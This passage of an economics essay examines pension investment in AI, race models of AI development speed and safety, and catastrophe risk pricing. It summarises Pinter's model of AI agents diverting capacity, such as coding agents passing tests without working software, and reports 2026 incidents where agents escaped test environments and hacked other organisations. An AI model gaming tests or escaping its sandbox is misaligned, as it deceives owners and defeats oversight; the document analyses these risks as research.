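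Calvello argues that many union funds have already adopted investment criteria that support workers, so these investments break the funds' own rules. There is also a financial argument, because when members lose their jobs, they and their employers stop paying into the fund, but it still has to pay existing pensions. Calvello says a fund can act on these concerns without sacrificing risk-adjusted returns.

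That last claim is the hardest to accept. Most venture capital now goes to AI, so a strict ban would rule out much of that market, although a ban on companies that openly aim to replace workers would cost less. The loss of contributions is a real problem but smaller than it looks. A worker who leaves also stops earning new pension rights, so the fund mainly loses the part of each contribution that was paying off an existing deficit.

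Chen's model, by contrast, gives pension funds a reason to invest in unlisted AI companies, since workers have few other ways to own them. A fund that refuses to invest gives up some of its members' insurance against losing their jobs to AI, and if other investors supply the money instead, the refusal saves no jobs. But this insurance works best when members' pensions rise with the value of the fund. If the fund promises a fixed pension, the gains make that promise safer and may lower future contributions, but they do not replace a laid-off member's wages.

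AI does not affect all members' jobs in the same way either. Members of a building union may get work constructing data centres while office workers in another union lose their jobs to the software that runs there. Calvello replies that the construction usually lasts a year or two and that a finished centre employs only 20 to 50 people.

American law gives pension trustees little room to consider members' jobs for their own sake. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which covers most private-sector pensions, requires trustees to act for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits to members and paying reasonable expenses. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial benefits such as retirement income. A trustee who accepted lower returns to protect members' jobs would probably breach that duty. The act does not cover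 funds for state and local government employees, which fall under state law.

An English court faced a similar dispute in *Cowan v Scargill* (1984). The union's trustees on the mineworkers' pension scheme would not approve an investment plan unless it excluded new overseas investments and investments in energy sources that competed with coal. The judge ruled against them, holding that members' best interests were normally their best financial interests and that any benefit to them from protecting the coal industry was too speculative and remote. Many beneficiaries no longer worked in the industry.

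English law allows some exceptions. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded in 2014 that trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and doing so does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. A British scheme could probably refuse to back a company like Artisan on that basis. Avoiding every AI company would be much harder to defend because they make up a fifth or more of the world's share indexes.

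In both countries, trustees can consider job losses that threaten the fund's own finances, whether by reducing contributions or by damaging its other investments. But one fund turning down one investment would struggle to pass Gosling's second test, because it could hardly show that its decision would make a difference.

Counting jobs would also mean favoring some members over others. A retiree with $400,000 in the same fund has no wages to protect, so the measure that leaves the worker $2,000 better off would cost her $8,000.

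## Would an owner of every firm want AI built more slowly than competition builds it?

When AI developers race, part of what they spend only determines which of them wins. Suppose N companies compete for a market worth V in profit to the winner, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. At that point each has spent V(N − 1)/N², for a total of V(N − 1)/N.

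With four companies and a prize of $100 billion, each spends $18.75 billion, for a total of $75 billion. Another $1 billion would raise a company's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth the $1 billion it costs. Each company wins $25 billion on average, so it expects to make $6.25 billion after subtracting its spending. An owner of all four gets the $100 billion whichever company wins, so would rather keep the $75 billion. The share of the prize wasted rises with the number of competitors, from half with two companies to 90% with ten.

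### Chips, delay and outside rivals

The race costs a diversified investor less than $75 billion, because some of the money goes to other companies in the same portfolio. If the developers spend $50 billion of it on chips, and the chip makers keep $30 billion as profit, the investor loses only $45 billion, which goes to things like electricity, factories and engineers' time.

Racing may also bring AI sooner. At a discount rate of 7%, receiving $100 billion one year earlier is worth about $6.5 billion. If AI will also add $500 billion to the value of the other companies in the portfolio, getting that one year earlier is worth another $33 billion. The investor's net loss from the race would then be only about $6 billion. If AI added a little more value to the other companies, the investor would prefer the race.

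Some of the companies racing to build AI are also outside the portfolio. Suppose the investor owns three of the four companies and the fourth is Chinese or unlisted. If the three act as one, the contest has two sides, and each side spends $25 billion. The three companies' combined expected profit rises from $18.75 billion to $25 billion, but the outsider's rises from $6.25 billion to $25 billion, so most of the gain from restraint goes to the outsider. If the investor owned the fourth company too, the other three could drop out and it could win while spending almost nothing.

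Even among listed companies, an index investor cares which one wins, because it owns a larger share of some than of others. The household with $125,000 in Vanguard's fund would gain roughly a third as much from a $1 billion rise in Anthropic's value as from a $1 billion rise in Alphabet's, even counting the Anthropic shares that Amazon and Alphabet own.

### Racing at the expense of safety

The simple contest wastes money but harms no one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of an AI disaster. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

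A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call "enmity". If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and neither would an owner with equal stakes in every team.

If the teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. Halving e lowers that probability to 60%, and reducing e to 0.2 lowers it to zero, so teams do not have to be completely indifferent to who wins. But an investor who gained a third as much from a rival's success as from their own team's would have an e of two thirds, and teams with the same e would still face a 70% chance of disaster.

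*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff in this kind of race. When e is zero, meaning the team does not care who wins, the payoff equals expected safety, so a joint owner would want as much safety as possible. This conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that nobody loses anything if AI arrives late. It also requires the people running the teams to be indifferent to who wins, and having diversified shareholders does not make them indifferent.

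*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Safety delays artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people, and this delay counts as a loss in the model. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

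When more than a certain number of companies compete to build AGI, they keep racing even though achieving it has a negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If winning has a negative expected value, and the other companies share the danger without the prize, an owner of every company would instead want to stop the race or move its resources into safety.

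However, giving AI companies less to spend can backfire. In this model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors they can also lower the risk, because companies spend some of the extra money on safety. An investor who persuaded a handful of developers to cut their budgets might get AI that arrived later and was more dangerous.

### How much slower would a joint owner go?

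*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the pace of AI development that would maximise the combined value of three competing labs. The estimate covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into making AI more capable, while 5% always goes to safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

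Slower development gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each level of capability. A lab will delay another month if the reduction in risk is worth more than the delay costs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a month's delay costs a joint owner 0.25% of the labs' value. A racing lab waits only if the month lowers risk by 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, a measure close to probability when risks are small. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the chance that a rival takes the prize.

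| Who sets the pace | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the joint owner's pace, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | 20 months for the two | 57% |
| Joint owner, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs whose chance of the prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
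| Joint owner with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three labs slows to the joint owner's pace, risk falls by just 27% as much as it would if all three did. This is a serious problem for investors who hope to start with the most cooperative company. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic, since in their model, when one company credibly slows down, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, whether rivals respond at all to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

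More safety research reduces risk less when labs are racing, because they use some of the added safety to go faster. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, they would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under a joint owner, the same safety effort would lower it to about 4%. Gan applies this argument to the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

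These probabilities are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research. When Gan tries a starting risk of 25% instead, a joint owner would lower it to about 4%, so there is much less to gain from slowing down.

In the model, delay helps only because safety research advances in the meantime. If safety knowledge never grew, a slower pace would just mean more months of living with dangerous systems, and a joint owner would not slow down.

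Gan also considers an owner of only the three labs, not the whole market. The model leaves out what the labs' customers would gain from earlier AI, which would make delay more expensive for a diversified investor. It also omits the damage a catastrophe would do to other companies, which would make delay more valuable. The model's figures allow a rough check on the first omission. If each month of delay cost the owner 0.75% instead of 0.25%, the best pace would take 55 months and leave a 12% risk. At 2.75% a month, it would take about 37 months and leave a 33% risk, still much slower and safer than the racing labs' 18 months and 75% risk.

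The answer is less certain if the starting risk is 25%. An owner who lost 1.7% of the labs' value for each month of delay, or about 20% a year, would then be content with the pace set by competition. A diversified investor who expects AI to raise profits enormously everywhere could expect a loss that large.

### When a joint owner would race too

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when two competing companies would race, when they would hold back, and when racing maximizes their combined profit. Each company can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while a safety threshold rises steadily at less than that maximum speed. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is beyond the threshold, and it ends both companies' profits.

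Suppose a company's own progress at full speed adds 20 percentage points a year to its profit growth, and its rival's progress at full speed takes away 10. Suppose also that safety advances at half that speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no risk of disaster. An owner of both companies choosing between these two courses would want them to race only if racing carried less than about a 5% annual risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing brings more combined profit than any other course when the risk is low and investors discount future profits heavily enough.

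A company whose rival will race regardless, however, adds 10 points a year to its own growth by racing instead of staying at the threshold. It ignores the losses this causes its rival, so it keeps racing until the annual risk exceeds about 10%. Between 5% and 10%, both companies would be better off holding back, but each will race if it expects the other to.

A joint owner would make the most difference in that middle range. Below it, the owner would want the race to go on. Above it, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can hold back out of self-interest. In the middle range, constant racing and holding back are both equilibria, so the companies may need only a reason to trust each other.

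Fudenberg and Koh's model is more hopeful than Gan's, in which labs fix their pace at the start and cannot react to one another. In their model, a company can speed up if its rival does, and that threat discourages both from speeding up first. The threat is weaker if companies can hide their progress. The longer a company can keep a new model secret from rivals, the larger the lead it can gain by speeding up.

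### When AI agents waste what their owners paid for

Companies that use AI, as well as those that develop it, can create a shared danger. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which every company hands its AI capacity to an agent that pursues both the company's profit and a score that is worthless to the owner. For example, a coding agent might use computing power to pass tests without writing software that works. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, calls this diversion.

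Diversion harms other companies because it makes a common loss more likely, such as an attack or a failure that spreads through shared systems. If X is the total capacity that all agents divert, the probability of the loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If diverting 10% of capacity carries a 1% chance of the loss, diverting 20% carries a chance of just under 2%.

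Market prices partly limit diversion. When agents divert more, companies have less useful AI and want fewer workers to use with it, so wages fall. Lower wages then make the remaining useful AI more profitable. In one of Pinter's examples, halving the amount of useful AI lowers output by only 13% but raises the value of an additional unit by 74%. An agent that cares about profit therefore has a stronger reason to return to useful work.

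The shared risk, by contrast, leads each agent to divert more when other agents divert a lot. The common loss destroys part of each company's income but doesn't change the agent's score, because a coding agent has already passed its test by the time the loss occurs. Heavy diversion by others therefore makes profit less certain without affecting the score.

When this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In an extreme example where the loss destroys 99% of income, agents might divert 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, although the 35% outcome is unstable. Diversion can stay at 3% because useful work pays when everyone expects little diversion. It can also stay at 87%, because useful work no longer pays once everyone expects the loss.

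### Why companies install too much AI

Pinter next lets companies decide how much AI capacity to buy. In the single-industry version, they buy too much for three reasons. First, each company takes wages as given, but when all of them expand, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than any company had allowed for. Second, the added diversion raises the shared risk, which makes useful work even less attractive. Third, the higher risk makes everyone more likely to lose income.

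In Pinter's example, households would be best off with about 14% less capacity than companies choose to install. For each dollar spent on the last unit of capacity, the company that buys it gets a dollar of benefit, but households as a whole get about 70 cents.

The wage effect disappears if companies hire their workers before the agents decide how to use the capacity. The two effects of shared risk remain, so companies still install too much capacity. This result holds only if the risk feedback is not too strong. At an unstable outcome like the 35% one, a little more capacity would make households better off.

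### Owning every company without deciding for them

The most important assumption here is that households own all the companies and receive all the profits and wages. No founder has a fortune tied up in one company, and investors' interests don't conflict with workers', because profits and wages are fixed shares of output. In the model of over-automation, by contrast, slowing down could help workers at shareholders' expense. Here, even an owner living on dividends alone would want less capacity than companies install. Companies still install too much because each is too small to change the shared risk noticeably and so takes it as given.

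Suppose an investor owns 1,000 companies. Each can install capacity that adds $100,000 to its own profit but raises the chance of a common loss, at an average cost of $150 to every company. A company that installs it gains $99,850, but the investor loses $50,000, because the added risk costs the whole portfolio $150,000. If every company does the same, the investor is $50 million worse off, even though each manager acted in their own company's interest.

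Better pricing of risk would not solve this. Households in Pinter's model can trade claims that pay out only if the loss happens, so share prices fully reflect the danger. A company can see from those prices what its own exposure to the loss costs, but it still doesn't pay for raising everyone else's exposure.

Economists who study common ownership, in which the same large investors own several competitors, usually assume that this problem has gone away. *Characteristics Design* (2026), for instance, assumes that companies with common owners maximise those shareholders' total returns rather than each company's own profits. In Pinter's model, such companies still maximise their own profits. A universal owner's case for restraint depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

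In venture capital, common owners do seem to decide for several companies at once. Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied drug startups and found that when two competitors shared an investor, the investor tended to hold back projects and withhold money at the one that was behind. The effect was stronger where research cost more, which is consistent with the investor wanting to avoid paying for the same research twice. The owner of all four companies in the opening contest would do the same.

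In an early abstract, Li, Liu and Taylor reported that 39% of the startups shared an investor with a close competitor, but they found the effect only in some circumstances, such as when the investor had a larger stake. Venture investors can also refuse to fund the next stage. An index fund has no such power over a company that pays for its data centres from its own cash flow, and it can't outvote the founders who control some of the biggest developers.

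Spreading share ownership more widely, or waiting for index funds to grow, would not by itself slow AI development. That requires a limit on all the companies together, which could come from a government, an industry agreement that companies cannot easily break, or a group of shareholders with enough votes at enough companies. Shareholders who told rival companies to slow down together might face questions under competition law. Gan thinks there is a case for treating standards on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

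A single decision-maker is not necessarily better, either. Pinter considers what happens if many companies hand their AI agents to one outside controller. The controller has a reason to divert less, because it takes account of the danger to all its clients, but also a reason to divert more, because diversion lowers the wages they pay. Putting more companies under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion. A shareholder who could direct every employer would be similarly tempted to hold wages down.

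### When companies build too little

With two industries, the market can also build too little AI in one of them. Suppose the final product combines software and devices, and software agents divert a lot of capacity while device agents divert hardly any. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work on software then pays better, so software agents divert less of their existing capacity.

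When a device maker installs AI, the software industry benefits. The device maker gets none of that benefit, so it invests too little. This is also an externality, but a positive one, and an owner of both industries would want device makers to install more AI than they choose to.

In Pinter's numerical example, agents in the first industry divert about 61% of their capacity, compared with 0.25% in the second. Adding one unit of capacity to the second industry reduces total diversion by 0.02 units, while adding one to the first raises it by 0.63. Households gain from a small expansion of the second industry and from a small cut in the first. About 94% of the gain from expanding the second industry comes through prices, and very little comes from lower risk.

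The effect of a limit therefore depends on which companies it applies to. A small charge on AI capacity would help households if it applied to the first industry and harm them if it applied to the second. The same charge on both would still help, because the benefit from restraining the first industry is larger than the harm from restraining the second. An owner who wanted every company in the portfolio to cut back equally would gain something, but less than an owner who could tell the industries apart.

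Pinter tried 27 combinations of how strongly the two industries' agents value their scores. Expanding the second industry made households better off in 25 combinations but reduced total diversion in only 14. A small common charge helped in all 27. Within this example, the cases for building more AI in one industry and slightly less overall are therefore both fairly robust.

The exception also depends on customers needing both products. If they can easily replace software with devices, software's price does not rise enough to draw its agents back to useful work. At the labour share of revenue in Pinter's example, the effect disappears once a 1% change in relative prices shifts relative demand by 3.5% or more. Companies then install too much AI in any industry whose agents divert capacity, as in the single-industry model.

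Nobody has measured which real industries resemble Pinter's software and which resemble the devices. But a diversified investor has some reason to treat AI differently in businesses where the work is easy to check than in businesses where agents can fake results.

### Moving money from capacity to checking

Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to earn credit for software that doesn't work. When companies share the risk of a loss, they may spend too little or too much on verification. One company's verification protects everyone from the shared loss, which is a reason to expect too little spending. But when all companies verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. Without the shared risk, households would be slightly better off with less verification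 than companies choose.

Moving money from capacity to verification has a clearer result. If all companies buy a little less AI and spend the savings on checking it better, useful output stays about the same at first, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. Agents divert less, so the shared risk falls, which leads them to do more useful work. Households gain even when more verification alone would not help them.

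This kind of caution is attractive to an investor because companies as a group lose almost no output. A company that did it alone would still lose slightly, since it had already chosen the mix that suited it best and most of the benefit of the lower risk would go to others.

### How much capacity do agents divert now?

To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked four AI models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, for plausible figures. Each gave three assessments of an imaginary population of 10,000 software companies over one year. They estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive it. A common loss meant an event that destroys at least 5% of total output.

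Under the central estimates, agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the annual chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Multiplying each chance by the income lost gives an average annual loss between 0.01% and 0.24% of income. The feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and none of the twelve assessments allows a second outcome with high diversion.

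This is weak evidence that diversion is low, as Pinter acknowledges, because the AI models had mostly assumed it. It is also odd to rely on AI systems to judge how far AI can be trusted. The more informative finding is that, if diversion is as low as the AI models suggest, shared risk does little to increase it. In the one-industry model, companies would still install somewhat too much AI, but an investor would gain little from correcting this.

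The AI models supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of the less favourable ones the annual chance of a common loss is much higher, at about 68% and 83%. Nobody assigned probabilities to those scenarios, so they cannot be averaged with the rest. Pinter also combined values from within the ranges of a single response and found that they allow three different levels of diversion, so a change in expectations alone could move the economy from low diversion to high.

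## How should a portfolio weigh a small chance of catastrophe?

A 50% chance of losing 1% of a portfolio, a 1% chance of losing half of it and a 0.5% chance of losing all of it have the same average loss, 0.5% of the portfolio. They therefore count equally in the inequality, where the benefit of avoiding a loss is d times L, but the portfolio's owners would see them very differently.

Share prices fall after an incident, such as a cyberattack that closes several banks for a week, but they regain most of the loss as the economy recovers. In a lasting market-wide loss, companies become permanently less profitable, which could happen if repeated attacks made power grids and payment systems unreliable. A crash in overpriced AI shares is different because it can leave most companies' factories and customers intact. Human extinction would kill the investors and reduce the portfolio's value to zero.

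### Would an accident stop the industry?

One argument for caution applies even without a risk of catastrophe. A serious accident would bring bans, lawsuits and lost trust, so AI companies that spend money on safety are protecting their own profits. If that is right, x in the inequality is negative, and even someone who owned only AI companies should want more caution. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) adds that uncertainty about AI's risks already puts off business customers, and that some suppliers have offered unlimited compensation for certain losses to keep sales up.

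Nuclear power shows that one accident can stop an industry, though not in every country. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan took its other reactors out of service, and by May 2012 none was running. The first restart under new safety rules came in August 2015. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in 2023. Most of these reactors belonged to companies that had nothing to do with Fukushima. France and the United States kept nearly all of theirs open.

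An investor who owns the whole AI industry should worry more about a small chance of catastrophe than any single company does. Suppose there are four AI companies, and an accident at one would lead governments to halt them all, at a cost of $100 billion each. A $3 billion test at one company would lower the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. That would save the company $2 billion on average, less than the test costs, so the company skips it. An investor who owns all four would want the test run, because it would save the four companies a total of $8 billion on average.

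In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two leading developers escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic later told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form.

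So far, officials have mostly demanded information. A White House task force ordered AI companies to report and fix such incidents, but its statement named no penalties, as Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on incidents, safeguards and marketing. It also plans to make executives testify, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. A public interest law group is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

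The European Commission has gone furthest. Its AI Office found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and formally requested more, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The maximum fine is 3% of annual sales, although lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. A company with sales of $50 billion and a market value of $1.5 trillion would pay at most $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of its value.

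None of these measures has banned either company's products. Anthropic's record stock market listing came five weeks after the Federal Trade Commission sent its demands, and investors are unlikely to have bought the shares if they expected incidents like these to shut the industry down.

But the escapes did little lasting damage, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to an AI accident that killed people. AI might also be harder to give up than nuclear power. Japan and Germany could burn more gas and coal, but a country that banned advanced AI might fear falling behind countries that did not. Closing only the company at fault would be easier and would cost an index investor much less, because many of its customers would move to rivals in the same portfolio.

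A wider halt would also hurt companies that use AI. Two consultants at the pensions adviser Hymans Robertson warn in Actuarial Post's *Recent AI developments* that tighter regulation and slower deployment could reduce AI companies' profits and change how quickly other businesses become more productive. Avoiding such a halt is a good financial reason to pay for testing that costs AI companies 1% of their value, but not to accept a long delay now, because the delay would cause much of the loss that the investor hopes to avoid.

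The argument for caution is also weaker when it rests on the public's reaction than when it rests on the damage itself. An investor who fears only a ban could lobby against bans instead of paying for safety, and a company with the same fear has a reason to hide its incidents.

### How much risk must caution remove?

Suppose a measure takes 10% off AI companies that make up a third of the portfolio, and its only benefit is a lower chance of a lasting market-wide loss. It costs the portfolio 3.3%. To pay for itself, it must lower the probability of the loss by at least

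d = cost / L

The answer is 3.3% divided by 0.5, or about 6.7 percentage points, if the event would destroy half of the portfolio, and 3.3 points if it would destroy everything.

| Fall in AI companies' value | Cost to the portfolio | Cut needed if the event destroys 20% | Cut needed if it destroys half | Cut needed if it destroys everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.33% | 1.7 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
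| 10% | 3.3% | 16.7 points | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 30% | 10% | 50 points | 20 points | 10 points |

A measure can be worth its cost only if the event is at least this likely without it, because no measure can lower a probability below zero. An investor who sees a 5% chance of losing half the portfolio should reject the measure that costs AI companies 10%, even if it would remove the danger, but should accept one that costs them 1% if it lowers the chance to 4.3%.

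These thresholds are for an investor who cares only about averages. Moreira Tomei and colleagues give a simple way to include dislike of risk:

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

E is the average outcome, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. They think investors behave as if λ were low during AI booms. If the event starts with a 10% chance and would destroy half the portfolio, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the break-even cut in that chance from 6.7 percentage points to 3.8.

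This formula understates the harm from near-total losses because it counts them only as more variation. In Chen's model of AI shares, each dollar instead becomes more valuable as people get poorer. If risk aversion in this kind of model is set at 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to an investor after she loses half her money, and 100 times as much after she loses 90%.

| Event, with a 10% starting chance | Only averages count | λ = 0.5 | Risk aversion of 2 |
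|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys half the portfolio | 6.7 points | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Destroys 90% of the portfolio | 3.7 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |

The two methods give similar results when the portfolio loses half its value, but their results differ by a factor of three when it loses 90%. So for the worst events, a fund's attitude to risk can matter more than its estimate of the damage.

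A longer horizon also lowers the annual risk reduction needed to justify a safety measure, if the benefit lasts. Suppose a measure costs 3.3% once. An investor with a 20-year horizon needs it to lower the annual chance of losing half the portfolio by a third of a percentage point, which adds up to 6.7 points. A fund that looks 40 years ahead needs only a sixth of a point a year. An investor who plans to sell in two years needs 3.3 points a year, unless buyers will pay more for shares in a safer economy. Six months of testing on one model would probably not reduce risk for 20 years, because its developer will soon replace the model, but a lasting improvement in how companies test every model might.

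Estimates of how much risk any real measure would remove are mostly guesswork. In Gan's model, a joint owner of the labs would cut a 25% chance of catastrophe to about 4%. That reduction of about 21 percentage points is enough for any event in the 10% row of the first table, but the long slowdown needed to achieve it would probably cost the portfolio far more than 3.3%. In Pinter's central estimates, the annual chance of a common loss is at most 1.3%. Even if every such loss halved the portfolio, a measure that eliminated these losses would take about five years to remove 6.7 percentage points of risk.

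### Why a portfolio undercounts extinction

Share prices can partly reflect the risk of extinction. Suppose investors require a return 5 percentage points above dividend growth, so they pay $20 for each dollar of annual dividends. If they come to believe there is a 1% chance each year that all dividends will stop permanently, the required gap rises to 6 points and the price falls by a sixth, to $16.67. As in Chen's pricing model, extinction affects the price in the same way as any other event that would wipe out every company.

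But a portfolio can't lose more than its own value. For a saver with $300,000, a 3.3% cost is $10,000. If she counts only her portfolio, she breaks even when that $10,000 lowers the chance of losing everything by 3.3 percentage points. If the same event would kill her, and she values her life at $10 million, she breaks even when it lowers the risk by just 0.1 points, a reduction about 33 times smaller.

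American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, and it cannot be applied to large ones. At that value, avoiding a 3.3-percentage-point risk of death would be worth $330,000, more than this saver has.

Insurance cannot protect a portfolio against human extinction. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest that large AI incidents could create a market for catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. The insurer then uses that money to pay claims. This could work well for a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, but nobody would buy protection against extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payout. Investors would therefore have no market price from which to tell that the danger was growing.

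### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to put numbers on what people, as opposed to portfolios, should accept. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), consumption grows at a rate g for as long as society uses advanced AI, but each year of use carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it while

v < g/δ

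where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, which makes v roughly 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10 and society should use it. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5 and society should not even start.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI. That point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. Suppose the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, which is a risk aversion of 1, society would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, extra consumption loses its appeal faster, and society would stop after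 four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk.

In Jones's second model, adopting AI raises growth permanently from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, 1% of people die each year. The model discounts the future by 1% a year, before allowing for deaths, and again sets v at 6. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
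|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, satisfaction from consumption has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth does. An investor who cares only about a fund's expected value has no such ceiling. She should accept any risk of total loss below 50% if AI would otherwise double the fund, and any risk below 90% if it would multiply the fund by ten.

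The model also implies that rich people should be less willing than poor people to take the gamble, because extra consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose by dying. The households with the largest portfolios therefore have the strongest personal reason for caution, even though they gain the most financially from faster AI.

Jones presents the numbers as illustrations, and changing only the assumed risk aversion moves the acceptable risk from 35% to 1.9%. The model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden extends *The A.I. Dilemma* to let society pause for safety work and keep growing without advanced AI, and finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones's model also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider extinction worse, which would lower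 the acceptable risk further.

### How much is safety worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that society will develop AI anyway and asks how much it should spend to make AI safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000).

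The main example makes these assumptions:

- without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, at the end of a ten-year period;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending equal to one full year's output would remove half of the removable part;
- the lives of future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For an average American, that is about $13,400 a year. Someone who cared only about a $300,000 portfolio would make a one-time payment of at most about $1,000 for the same reduction.

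The result is sensitive to how well the spending works. Under Jones's rough rule, society should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1. These are the share of removable risk that spending a year's output would remove (0.5), the number of years available (10), and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of output (0.6). The product here is 3, but it would be 0.3 if the chance of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%.

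Because nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones, including extinction risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, which makes it less persuasive. But some spending is justified under a wide range of assumptions, and giving even modest weight to future generations more than doubles the average.

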